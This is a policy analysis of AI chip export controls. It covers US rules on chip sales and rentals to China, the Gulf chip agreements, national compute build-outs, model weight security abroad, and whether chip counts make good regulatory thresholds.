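| CNAS estimate for China (900,000 H200s) | 14 billion | about 1,200 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| Khan's estimate for China (2 million H200s) | 32 billion | about 2,600 | 6.2 × 10^27 |

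A single buyer with 75,000 H200s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six and a half months. The cap would have spread the chips among more companies and slowed the largest runs, but frontier training at 2025 scale would still have been possible.

The two rules are hard to reconcile. The January rule allows a Chinese company to apply for tens of thousands of H200s at home, while the November rule requires a licence before it can rent 800 of them in Thailand. The rental limit may be meant mainly to restrict access to the newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy. That would explain only part of the difference, because the limit also covers the older Hopper chips.

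### How much the limit could slow Chinese developers

The case for the November rule depends on how much Chinese developers rely on rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a fifth of China's total computing power. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than domestic ones, so their share of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models is higher, about a third. ChinaTalk puts this at the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, more than twice the computing power of 200,000 GB300s and about the same as Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

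These figures come from a model and can change a lot. In April 2026, ChinaTalk had estimated that remote access provided more than a third of all Chinese computing power. More direct evidence comes from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Blackwell chips, which those developers could only have rented or smuggled.

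ChinaTalk's title puts the gain from the rule at six months of American lead. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If Chinese developers lost a third of their frontier computing power, the rest would have to grow 1.5-fold to make up the loss. That takes six months if computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, or four months if it grows 3.3-fold, the recent rate for the world's largest single site. The estimate assumes BIS denies all the licences and developers find no substitute, so it is close to a maximum.

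H200 sales could provide such a substitute. If BIS approved 900,000 of them, Chinese companies would gain three quarters as much peak computing power as ChinaTalk estimates they rent for frontier work. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, and the two quantities aren't perfectly comparable. Still, generous approvals under the January rule could undo much of the effect of the November rule.

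John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the restriction, saying the rule would help protect America's lead in AI (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Fedasiuk also considers it a major improvement but expects its success to depend on enforcement.

### Whether the limit helps Huawei

Nvidia and AMD opposed the 2025 caps, arguing that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese chips. That argument is stronger for buyers in China. A developer that can't rent GB300s has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Its orders would give Huawei money to develop better products, and the developer might not return to Nvidia after switching. Selling H200s to China could slow this shift by keeping developers on Nvidia's software.

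In the short run, Huawei can gain only if it can make more chips. Chinese developers would need about 23 data centres like the one at Wuhu, which has the computing power of 53,000 H100s, to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. If Chinese factories already sell all the AI chips they can make, extra demand will at first mostly raise prices.

BIS also tried to stop Chinese designers from getting around this shortage by using foreign factories. The November rule gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a Chinese-designed chip doesn't need a licence, which makes Huawei more dependent on factories in China. Over many years, the shortage could also encourage China to build enough factories of its own, but neither side in the argument can yet show how large that effect will be.

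### Whether BIS may regulate renting

BIS had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered regulating such services in the mid-2000s, until its legal office concluded that the department lacked the authority. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule.

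BIS has a good legal case for regulating new shipments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate the export of goods, and the rule requires a licence to send a chip to a data centre that the exporter knows will serve certain customers. Export law has long considered how a product will be used.

The answer is weaker for chips already abroad. When an operator in Thailand accepts a Chinese customer, no chip changes hands or crosses a border. BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", which its rules cover, but a court might consider it the sale of a service.

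Existing contracts raise the same problem. A data centre that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the licence would lift, so an operator may not know what it would be violating by continuing.

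BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres used mainly by one Chinese company, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centres "contestable". Operators that relied on BIS's published advice about computing services would have a reasonable defence, but they may not want to challenge BIS because it decides whether they can buy more chips.

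### Enforcement

BIS has limited means of finding violations, because shipping records don't show who logs in to a server. It depends on sellers to ask the right questions and data centres to answer truthfully. Hiding a customer is easier than hiding a large shipment, although long training runs on hundreds of chips leave traces in payment records and network traffic.

Political support is also uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling a crackdown on diversion. It also reports that, a week after the rule came out, Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a still unresolved scandal over diversion and espionage. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

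In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between strict enforcement and a "transactional approach", in which Washington would bargain with Beijing over technology controls, but called a course between the two more likely. Case-by-case licensing suits that middle course because officials could approve more rentals or H200 sales when relations improve and fewer when they worsen, without changing either rule.

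## Why governments bargain over clusters of this size

Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the United States reached a preliminary agreement in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres and cut its AI ties with China. Governments rarely attach such terms to commercial hardware sales, and both sides acted as if computing power on this scale brings influence. The draft rule of 2026 would have offered similar bargains to the rest of the world.

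### The strategic argument

The argument for treating large clusters as a government concern starts from the economic and military advantages that the most capable AI models give a country. Building and running these models takes large clusters, which need chips that only a few firms can supply. By this reasoning, a government that controls the chips, or has the clusters on its territory, gains influence over other governments.

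CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes an extreme version of the argument's first step, the belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century. Nobody can test that belief, but the argument also works if better models only help a country's companies, spies and weapons designers outdo their rivals.

Even the weaker claim is disputed. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the countries that spread new technology throughout their economies gained most from past industrial revolutions, even when others led in inventing it. A lead in AI may also be short. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI unveiled o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and charged about 4% of OpenAI's price.

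A few months can still matter in fields like hacking, where an attacker needs to find a flaw before the defender repairs it. Using AI throughout an economy also takes a lot of chips, because every request requires inference. If Ding is right, a government has less reason to want 200,000 chips for training and more reason to want them for serving its businesses and public offices.

DeepSeek's success also led many people to doubt that frontier AI needs large clusters. Rhodium Group argued in response that developers with more chips would copy DeepSeek's methods and use them to build larger models. Training compute has grown since then, which supports Rhodium's argument.

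CSIS raises a harder objection to American policy, which is that a rival can keep up without having as many chips as the United States, as long as one developer has enough of them in one place. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. A cluster of 200,000 would use about 4% of China's total.

But most of China's chips are much slower than a GB300. At the average speed of those in the Huawei data centre at Wuhu, China would need about 1.6 million chips, more than a third of the projected total, to match 200,000 GB300s. Concentrating its chips could keep one Chinese developer competitive for a while, but would leave others in the country short of them. CSIS expects the strategy to fail eventually, because it thinks a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030.

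The supply of chips depends on a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of some of the machines TSMC uses. American control therefore depends on other governments. In early 2025, according to Rhodium Group, Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had reportedly raised the share of working chips on its Huawei AI production line from 20% to 40% within a year, which doubles the output from the same amount of silicon.

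Restrictions also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Huawei tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE, according to a Russian trade publication's account of Wall Street Journal reporting (ServerNews, *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, 2026). For now, the shortage of Chinese chips protects the American position.

It is less certain that control over chips brings lasting influence. Chips keep working after they are sold, so a threat to stop sales affects only future purchases. But the buyer's advantage fades quickly. The record for computing power at a single site has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a site that equals the record today will have about a tenth of the record computing power in two years. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, which gives the supplier influence for as long as nobody else sells comparable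 chips.

### The Gulf agreements

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), starting with 1 GW. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the company.

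The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts its cost at $30 billion. The site would hold roughly 310,000 to 490,000 GB300s, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling, so one year of the reported chip quota would more than fill it.

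Freifeld's sources said the quota would last at least until 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the deal's lifetime. That total is consistent with 100,000 GB300s a year for four to six years.

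One year's quota of GB300s would have had 38 times the total processing performance (TPP) that the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed all ordinary buyers in one country over three years. The deal gave nobody an automatic right to the chips, although SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described a "guaranteed import quota". Exporters still had to apply for licences, and the Commerce Department granted them slowly.

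| Date | Decision | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary deal for 500,000 chips a year | G42 (20%) and American companies (80%) |
| October 2025 | First licences, for chips worth billions of dollars | American companies in the UAE |
| November 2025 | Approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | G42 and Humain |
| July 2026 | Purchases without a licence | UAE government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until April 2027 |

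Reports differ on the value of the first licences, although they rely on the same Bloomberg story. TechInformed reports "several billion dollars' worth" of chips, while Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports tens of billions. At the capital costs estimated for Colossus 2 and Abilene, $5 billion pays for a data centre with about 60,000 GB300s and $20 billion for one with about 250,000. The lower figure fits the campus's slow construction better.

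The approvals of 19 November 2025 were the first for Gulf companies under the agreements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is less than a fifth of the number in the later draft rule, but at 40% utilisation, 35,000 GB300s could still complete a training run the size of the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model, in about five and a half months.

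Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement didn't describe. BIS was to discuss the details with them and monitor compliance.

Humain's approval covered nearly twice the 18,000 GB300s planned for its first phase. The Chinese-language UA.News article *从石油到人工智能* reports that Humain and Nvidia plan up to 500 megawatts (MW) of data centres over five years. That would be enough for about 155,000 to 245,000 GB300s, so Humain could be above or below the 200,000-chip line by the end of the plan.

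### Licence-free chips for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS began letting certain buyers in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for everyone else. The UAE's government agencies, including the armed forces, qualify, but state-owned companies need separate approval from BIS.

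Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42, which is the UAE's leading AI company, and Core42 have approval for 270 days. They have to apply again unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027.

The main reasons BIS gave for the new status were the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited trade, Emirati investment in the United States and the country's improved export controls. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* notes that the UAE is the only member of its new country group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries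 coordinate their controls. Saudi Arabia isn't in that country group.

The UAE reaffirmed its commitment to match its own AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It has separately made a much larger pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Mubadala, one of the UAE's largest sovereign funds, manages about $385 billion, so it is unclear how much of that pledge is new money.

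### What had arrived by late 2026

In August 2026, Khazna, the company building the campus, said it had enclosed two 100 MW data centre buildings and was installing equipment. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes a Khazna executive who still expected to hand over capacity to customers that year. The two buildings could hold 60,000 to 100,000 GB300s, at least 1.7 times as many as G42's November approval covered.

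*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) reported in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and that everything beyond it was still only planned. In January, G42 had said it expected its first advanced chips within months. None of these accounts gives the number of chips installed at the campus, so the reported quota of 500,000 a year is a poor guide to how many the UAE has.

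Some computing power is already running elsewhere in the UAE. The Abu Dhabi company Aleria says it serves government and business customers there, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). Aleria's latest expansion is much larger in the United States than in the UAE. It is putting 8,640 chips of the GB300's generation into a US site, with plans for 16,000, while its next order for the UAE is 28 racks, or about 2,000 chips if each rack holds 72.

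### What Washington wants

American officials have several aims, which call for different terms.

| Aim | Terms that serve it | What the Gulf agreements contain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep frontier training at home | Limits on clusters abroad | No limit on training reported, but matching investment in American sites |
| Protect model weights | Trusted operators and secure buildings | Most of the UAE's chips for American companies, plus security conditions |
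| Prevent diversion | Inspections and reports | Reporting conditions and an American export control officer in the UAE |
| Attract investment | A price for access | Dollar-for-dollar matching |
| Keep out Chinese suppliers | Exclusive partnerships | A promise by the UAE to cut AI ties with China |

Some of these aims conflict. Washington would be unlikely to help build one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi if its main aim were to keep frontier training at home. Matching investment reduces the conflict, because each dollar spent on chips in the UAE also brings a dollar of investment in American capacity, but it does not stop the Emirati site from training a frontier model.

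The agreements fit better with the aim of preventing diversion. Fortune reported fears that some of the chips would end up in China. The first licences went only to American companies, which have more to lose from breaking American export law than a local company does.

Investment was at least as important. TechInformed reports that Washington approved those licences after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) presents Emirati spending on American data centres, energy and chip factories as part of a long-term partnership. Both descriptions can be true, since an investment can be a condition of access and also a good business decision.

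Washington might prefer a large sale to a small one because it wants to keep out Chinese suppliers. Rhodium Group inferred that the AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to make other countries dependent on American technology before China could offer enough chips. The Trump administration rejected that rule's caps but seems to share this aim. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and predicts that the November approvals will set a precedent.

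Private interests may also have played a part. ServerNews reports that Trump declared $263 million in income from selling part of his stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Middle Eastern investors, including some from the UAE, had announced plans to invest $500 million in the company for a 49% share. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the money influenced the decision on chips.

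### Model weights at a foreign site

Training a model at home doesn't protect its weights if the developer then runs it abroad, because inference requires a full copy of the weights on site. The earlier example model, with 3.7 trillion weights, would take up 3.7 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, which one person could carry out on a disk.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to attacking the hardware. They set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought reaching that level would take years, even with government help.

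A foreign site adds to the difficulty because the host government controls the police, the electricity supply and the right of foreign staff to stay in the country. In the UAE, the national security adviser also controls the company leading the campus. American operators can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights everywhere except inside the chips and keeping the keys in the United States.

They can also limit how much data leaves the building. If 200,000 GB300s served the example model to users, they would produce about 23 megabytes of text a second. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about six months to copy all the weights. The limit would work less well for a smaller model, which has fewer weights and produces text faster, and it wouldn't stop someone from removing a disk.

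BIS abolished its control on model weights in November 2026, so companies no longer need a licence under that rule to send unpublished weights abroad. The protection of weights at foreign sites now depends more on the security conditions attached to the chips and on the developers. Developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent theft but may not spend enough to stop a determined government.

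### What the host brings and gains

Gulf states can offer American developers money and electricity. In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the grid, and a new AI campus can wait years. State-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, which The National considers the country's main advantage.

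The electricity demand would be very large for a small country. Stargate UAE's 1 GW would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full load, almost three times as much as all the country's data centres used in 2025. The whole 5 GW campus would raise national consumption by about a quarter. To supply data centres, the utilities are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant for $980 million. They have also financed a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should provide another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

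In return, the UAE hopes for new income as it reduces its dependence on oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). The country can earn money from electricity, buildings and G42's own chips, but if American companies own 80% of the chips, they will get most of the revenue from renting out computing power.

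The UAE can also profit by owning shares in American AI companies. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested early in Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Such investments give the UAE a share of the profits wherever the chips are, and they make the developers somewhat dependent on Gulf capital.

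Governments also want assured access to AI. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If chips become scarce, a government with a cluster on its own territory may expect its ministries and hospitals to be served first, but that depends on its contracts with the cluster's owners.

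### What a host controls in a crisis

If the UAE and the United States fell out, the American companies could stop their services, delete their model weights and withdraw their staff. The UAE government could seize the buildings, but without the weights it would have no frontier model to run. It would also have trouble getting spare parts and software updates from Nvidia, and the US government could refuse it new chips.

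G42's own chips would be more useful in that situation. The company could run models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's R1, without permission from any American developer. At the speed Nvidia measured on short texts, 35,000 GB300s could handle about eight million R1 conversations at once, enough for about three in four of the country's roughly 11 million people. This independence is real, but it would weaken as the chips wore out and better models appeared elsewhere.

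The UAE also has some power over the American companies, because it could cut off the electricity to equipment worth billions of dollars. That threat matters only if the companies can't move the work to another site. If the UAE carried it out, it would probably lose its future chip supply and put its military partnership with the United States at risk, so the threat is more useful for discouraging a sudden withdrawal than for winning concessions.

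The crisis that occurred was a war with a third country, Iran. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

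Hosting American computing power therefore didn't deter Iran, and it gave Iran another kind of target. But the war also strengthened the UAE's position in Washington, since its support for the American campaign was one reason it gained licence-free access in July.

Emirati officials have since reconsidered the design of the campus. The first phase is going ahead with added protection, while the remaining 4 GW will probably be spread across several sites, some of them underground. Officials are also considering air defences, and mountain facilities for the most sensitive data. The National warns that splitting clusters can make training less efficient. But if the 4 GW were divided equally among six sites, each would still have 667 MW, enough for at least 200,000 GB300s. G42 says that work is progressing as planned.

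### Europe and South Korea

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion investment facility. If the chips were GB300s, one gigafactory could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months.

By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states. These were early proposals rather than orders for chips. The facility would provide about €4 billion for each of five sites. A data centre with 100,000 GB300s costs roughly $8 billion at the American prices used here, so private investors would have to supply much of the money.

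A gigafactory would give Europeans ownership and a say in who uses the chips, but they would still depend on the United States as long as the chips come from Nvidia. Under the 2026 draft, a gigafactory with exactly 100,000 GB300s would have needed assurances from its host government, and a slightly larger one might have had to accept visits by American officials.

South Korea chose to buy GPUs directly. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 of them, divided among five buyers.

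| Buyer | Planned GPUs |
|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 |
| Samsung | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 |
| Naver | 60,000 |

South Korea's planned total is larger than the number in the draft rule, but no buyer would own more than about 60,000 chips. The government planned to start with 13,000 and add the rest over several years, so the headline figure described future purchases rather than existing computing power. The companies wanted the chips for different purposes, including chip manufacturing, cars and online services, so a single national training run is unlikely.

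South Korea has a bargaining advantage that the Gulf states lack. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, so Nvidia depends on them. This memory also matters for American policy on China. Rhodium Group described Huawei's AI chips as wholly dependent on Korean memory in early 2025.

### China's domestic build-out

China can't get the best American chips through a Gulf-style agreement, so its government is trying to make better use of what it has. The National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, is supposed to pool data centres across the country, much like an electrical grid. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, with 60% of the capacity in national hubs.

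CSIS calculated that five leading American developers had about 30 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as the Chinese planners were targeting. It assumed that each H100 runs at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is the chip's speed for sparse 8-bit operations. If the planners were counting dense 16-bit operations, their target equals about 300,000 H100s and the gap shrinks to about sevenfold. In either case, a national pool is better suited to many separate jobs than to training one large model.

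China's total stock is also uncertain. More than half of the 4.6 million chips that CSIS projected for the end of 2025 were slower Nvidia models made for the Chinese market, and about 1.9 million were Huawei's. CSIS assumed that Nvidia's deliveries would continue, but the United States interrupted sales of one of these models, the H20, for several months in 2025. CSIS also left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It warns that China has reasons to hide both its weaknesses and its largest clusters, which it could place, for example, near aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would attract less attention.

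Epoch AI has an estimate for the Wuhu site itself, which is firmer evidence than the national totals. About half of the site's chips are Nvidia H20s, so even this large Chinese data centre relies heavily on an American supplier. Its computing power is close to that of 21,000 GB300s, fewer than the 35,000 that the US government approved for G42.

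## Whether a chip count is a good threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever is above it to more scrutiny. It gives examples from other fields, such as closer supervision of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets and an exemption from some record-keeping under labour law for businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue. The report came from a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a bill on frontier AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

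Most risks increase gradually, so any fixed line is somewhat arbitrary. A good one should still do five things:

- cover the cases that matter
- leave the others alone
- rest on something measurable in advance, so that companies know their duties and governments can act in time
- be hard to get around
- stay useful for several years

California has written some of these tests into law. The state's frontier AI act, included in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions. Reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act will apply, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify if the act applies.

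More accurate measures of risk often become available later than a chip count. A model's capabilities are a better guide to its dangers than the number of chips used to train it, but nobody can test them until the model exists. The number of users is a good guide to how many people a failure would affect, but it is known only after release. *The California Report* recommends choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose, but accepts that a regulator may need a cruder one that is available sooner.

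### How a chip count does on these tests

The main advantage of a chip count is that governments can apply it before training starts. Companies order chips months before they can train anything on them, and an exporter knows the size of an order when it applies for a licence. There are also few suppliers to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies. The sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

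A threshold of 200,000 chips doesn't reliably identify who is training large models. About 64,000 GB300s are enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, and DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less computing power. A cloud company with 300,000 chips would exceed the threshold even if it rented them to thousands of customers, none of whom trained a large model.

A company can easily get around a chip count by spreading its chips over two countries or having a partner own half of them. The chipmaker can also change the count, because it decides what to sell as one chip. The GPU in a GB300 is already two large pieces of silicon joined together, and a future product could join four.

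A fixed count also becomes outdated as chips get faster. If chip speed keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, 200,000 new chips in three years will have about four times the computing power of 200,000 new chips today.

### The alternatives

Lawmakers and researchers have used or proposed at least six other measures. The fourth column of the table converts each threshold into GB300s where possible. For training compute, it gives the number of chips that would reach the threshold in 90 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

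| Measure | Rule or proposal | Threshold | In GB300s | Status in December 2026 | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | in force | safety |
| Training compute | California and New York acts | 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | in force in California, from 1 January 2027 in New York | safety |
| Cluster speed | 2023 US executive order | 10^20 FLOP/s | 40,000 at 16 bits | revoked in January 2025 | safety |
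| Total TPP | BIS rule on renting chips | 12 million TPP | 200 | in force | trade |
| Power | BIS advice to exporters | 10 MW | 3,000 to 4,000 | issued in May 2025 | trade |
| Developer's revenue | California and New York acts | $500 million a year | no equivalent | as above | safety |
| Cluster size | proposed treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 4 to 6 | proposal only | safety |
| Chip count | 2026 draft export rule | 200,000 GB300s | 200,000 | withdrawn | trade |

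The safety rules give people who develop or train models duties such as testing the models and reporting accidents. The trade rules determine who may buy or rent chips. BIS also gives safety reasons for its rules, including the danger of weapons, but a company can satisfy an export rule without testing a model.

### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers risky.

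California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. As National Law Review explains, every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. New York's act uses the same figure, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

The best-known defence of these laws is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that the company renting out the chips can check it. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. Compute rises with cost, so the threshold rarely affects small companies. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation,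 a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and a company that can pay for that can probably also afford to comply with a reporting requirement.

The two thresholds separate models by size fairly well, but by capability much less reliably. Estimates place GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the European line and below the American one, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the leading models of early 2025. They place DeepSeek's R1 below both lines and Saudi Aramco's much less prominent Metabrain slightly above the European one.

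It is also hard to decide which computation to count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The preamble to the EU act also includes the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only about 1%, and at most 14%, in the cases they knew. That reason is weaker now. Reinforcement learning took up most of the chip time for Reflection's Beam, so a law that ignored it would miss much of the training computation.

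### Cluster speed, TPP and megawatts

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold for hardware as well as one for models. Companies had to tell the government about any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, including its location. The rule covered only clusters in one data centre with a network of more than 100 gigabits per second between machines. The threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

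A speed threshold accounts for faster chips, but only if the law also specifies how to measure speed. The order set its threshold at 10^20 FLOP/s without giving a number format. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about 51,000 at 8 bits. The format matters even more for newer chips. It takes 40,000 GB300s to reach the threshold at 16 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits, and 6,700 at 4 bits.

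TPP, the unit used in American export law, has such a method and lets a regulator add up different kinds of chips. Its main flaw as a guide to training is that it gives full credit for a chip's 4-bit mode.

Power is the easiest of these measures to check from outside, because a large data centre needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A power threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a chip count. Pilz and colleagues' growth rates imply that computing per megawatt rose by about 25% a year. But power use doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, and a data centre full of ordinary web servers can also use 10 MW. That is one reason the figure works better as a prompt for exporters to ask questions than as a legal limit.

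### Revenue

California and New York define a "large frontier developer" by both training compute and revenue. The company must have trained a frontier model, a category based on training compute, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. In California, these companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally defined large developers by compute, but the legislature replaced that test with California's.

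A revenue test is simple because accountants already calculate revenue, and including affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the test by setting up a subsidiary. But companies often buy chips with investors' money, so a new company could raise $10 billion, build a large cluster and train a frontier model before it had sold anything. California's legislators seem to have accepted this gap knowingly. The act states that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

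The Institute for Law & AI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based only on the developer. The two states have in effect adopted such a combination, using compute to decide who has any duties and revenue to decide who has the most demanding ones.

### Proposals for a treaty

Researchers have also proposed thresholds for international agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a "Compute Pause Button", a limit built into the hardware or the supply of chips. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

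*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four specify thresholds. The table shows those four, with cluster speeds converted into the equivalent number of H100s at 16-bit precision.

| Lead author | Training runs banned above | Training runs monitored or licensed above | Clusters banned above | Clusters monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
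| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 101,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The proposals all aim to prevent dangerous AI, but the thresholds at which they would ban training differ by a factor of a thousand. Both limits on cluster speed would prohibit a cluster of 200,000 H100s or GB300s.

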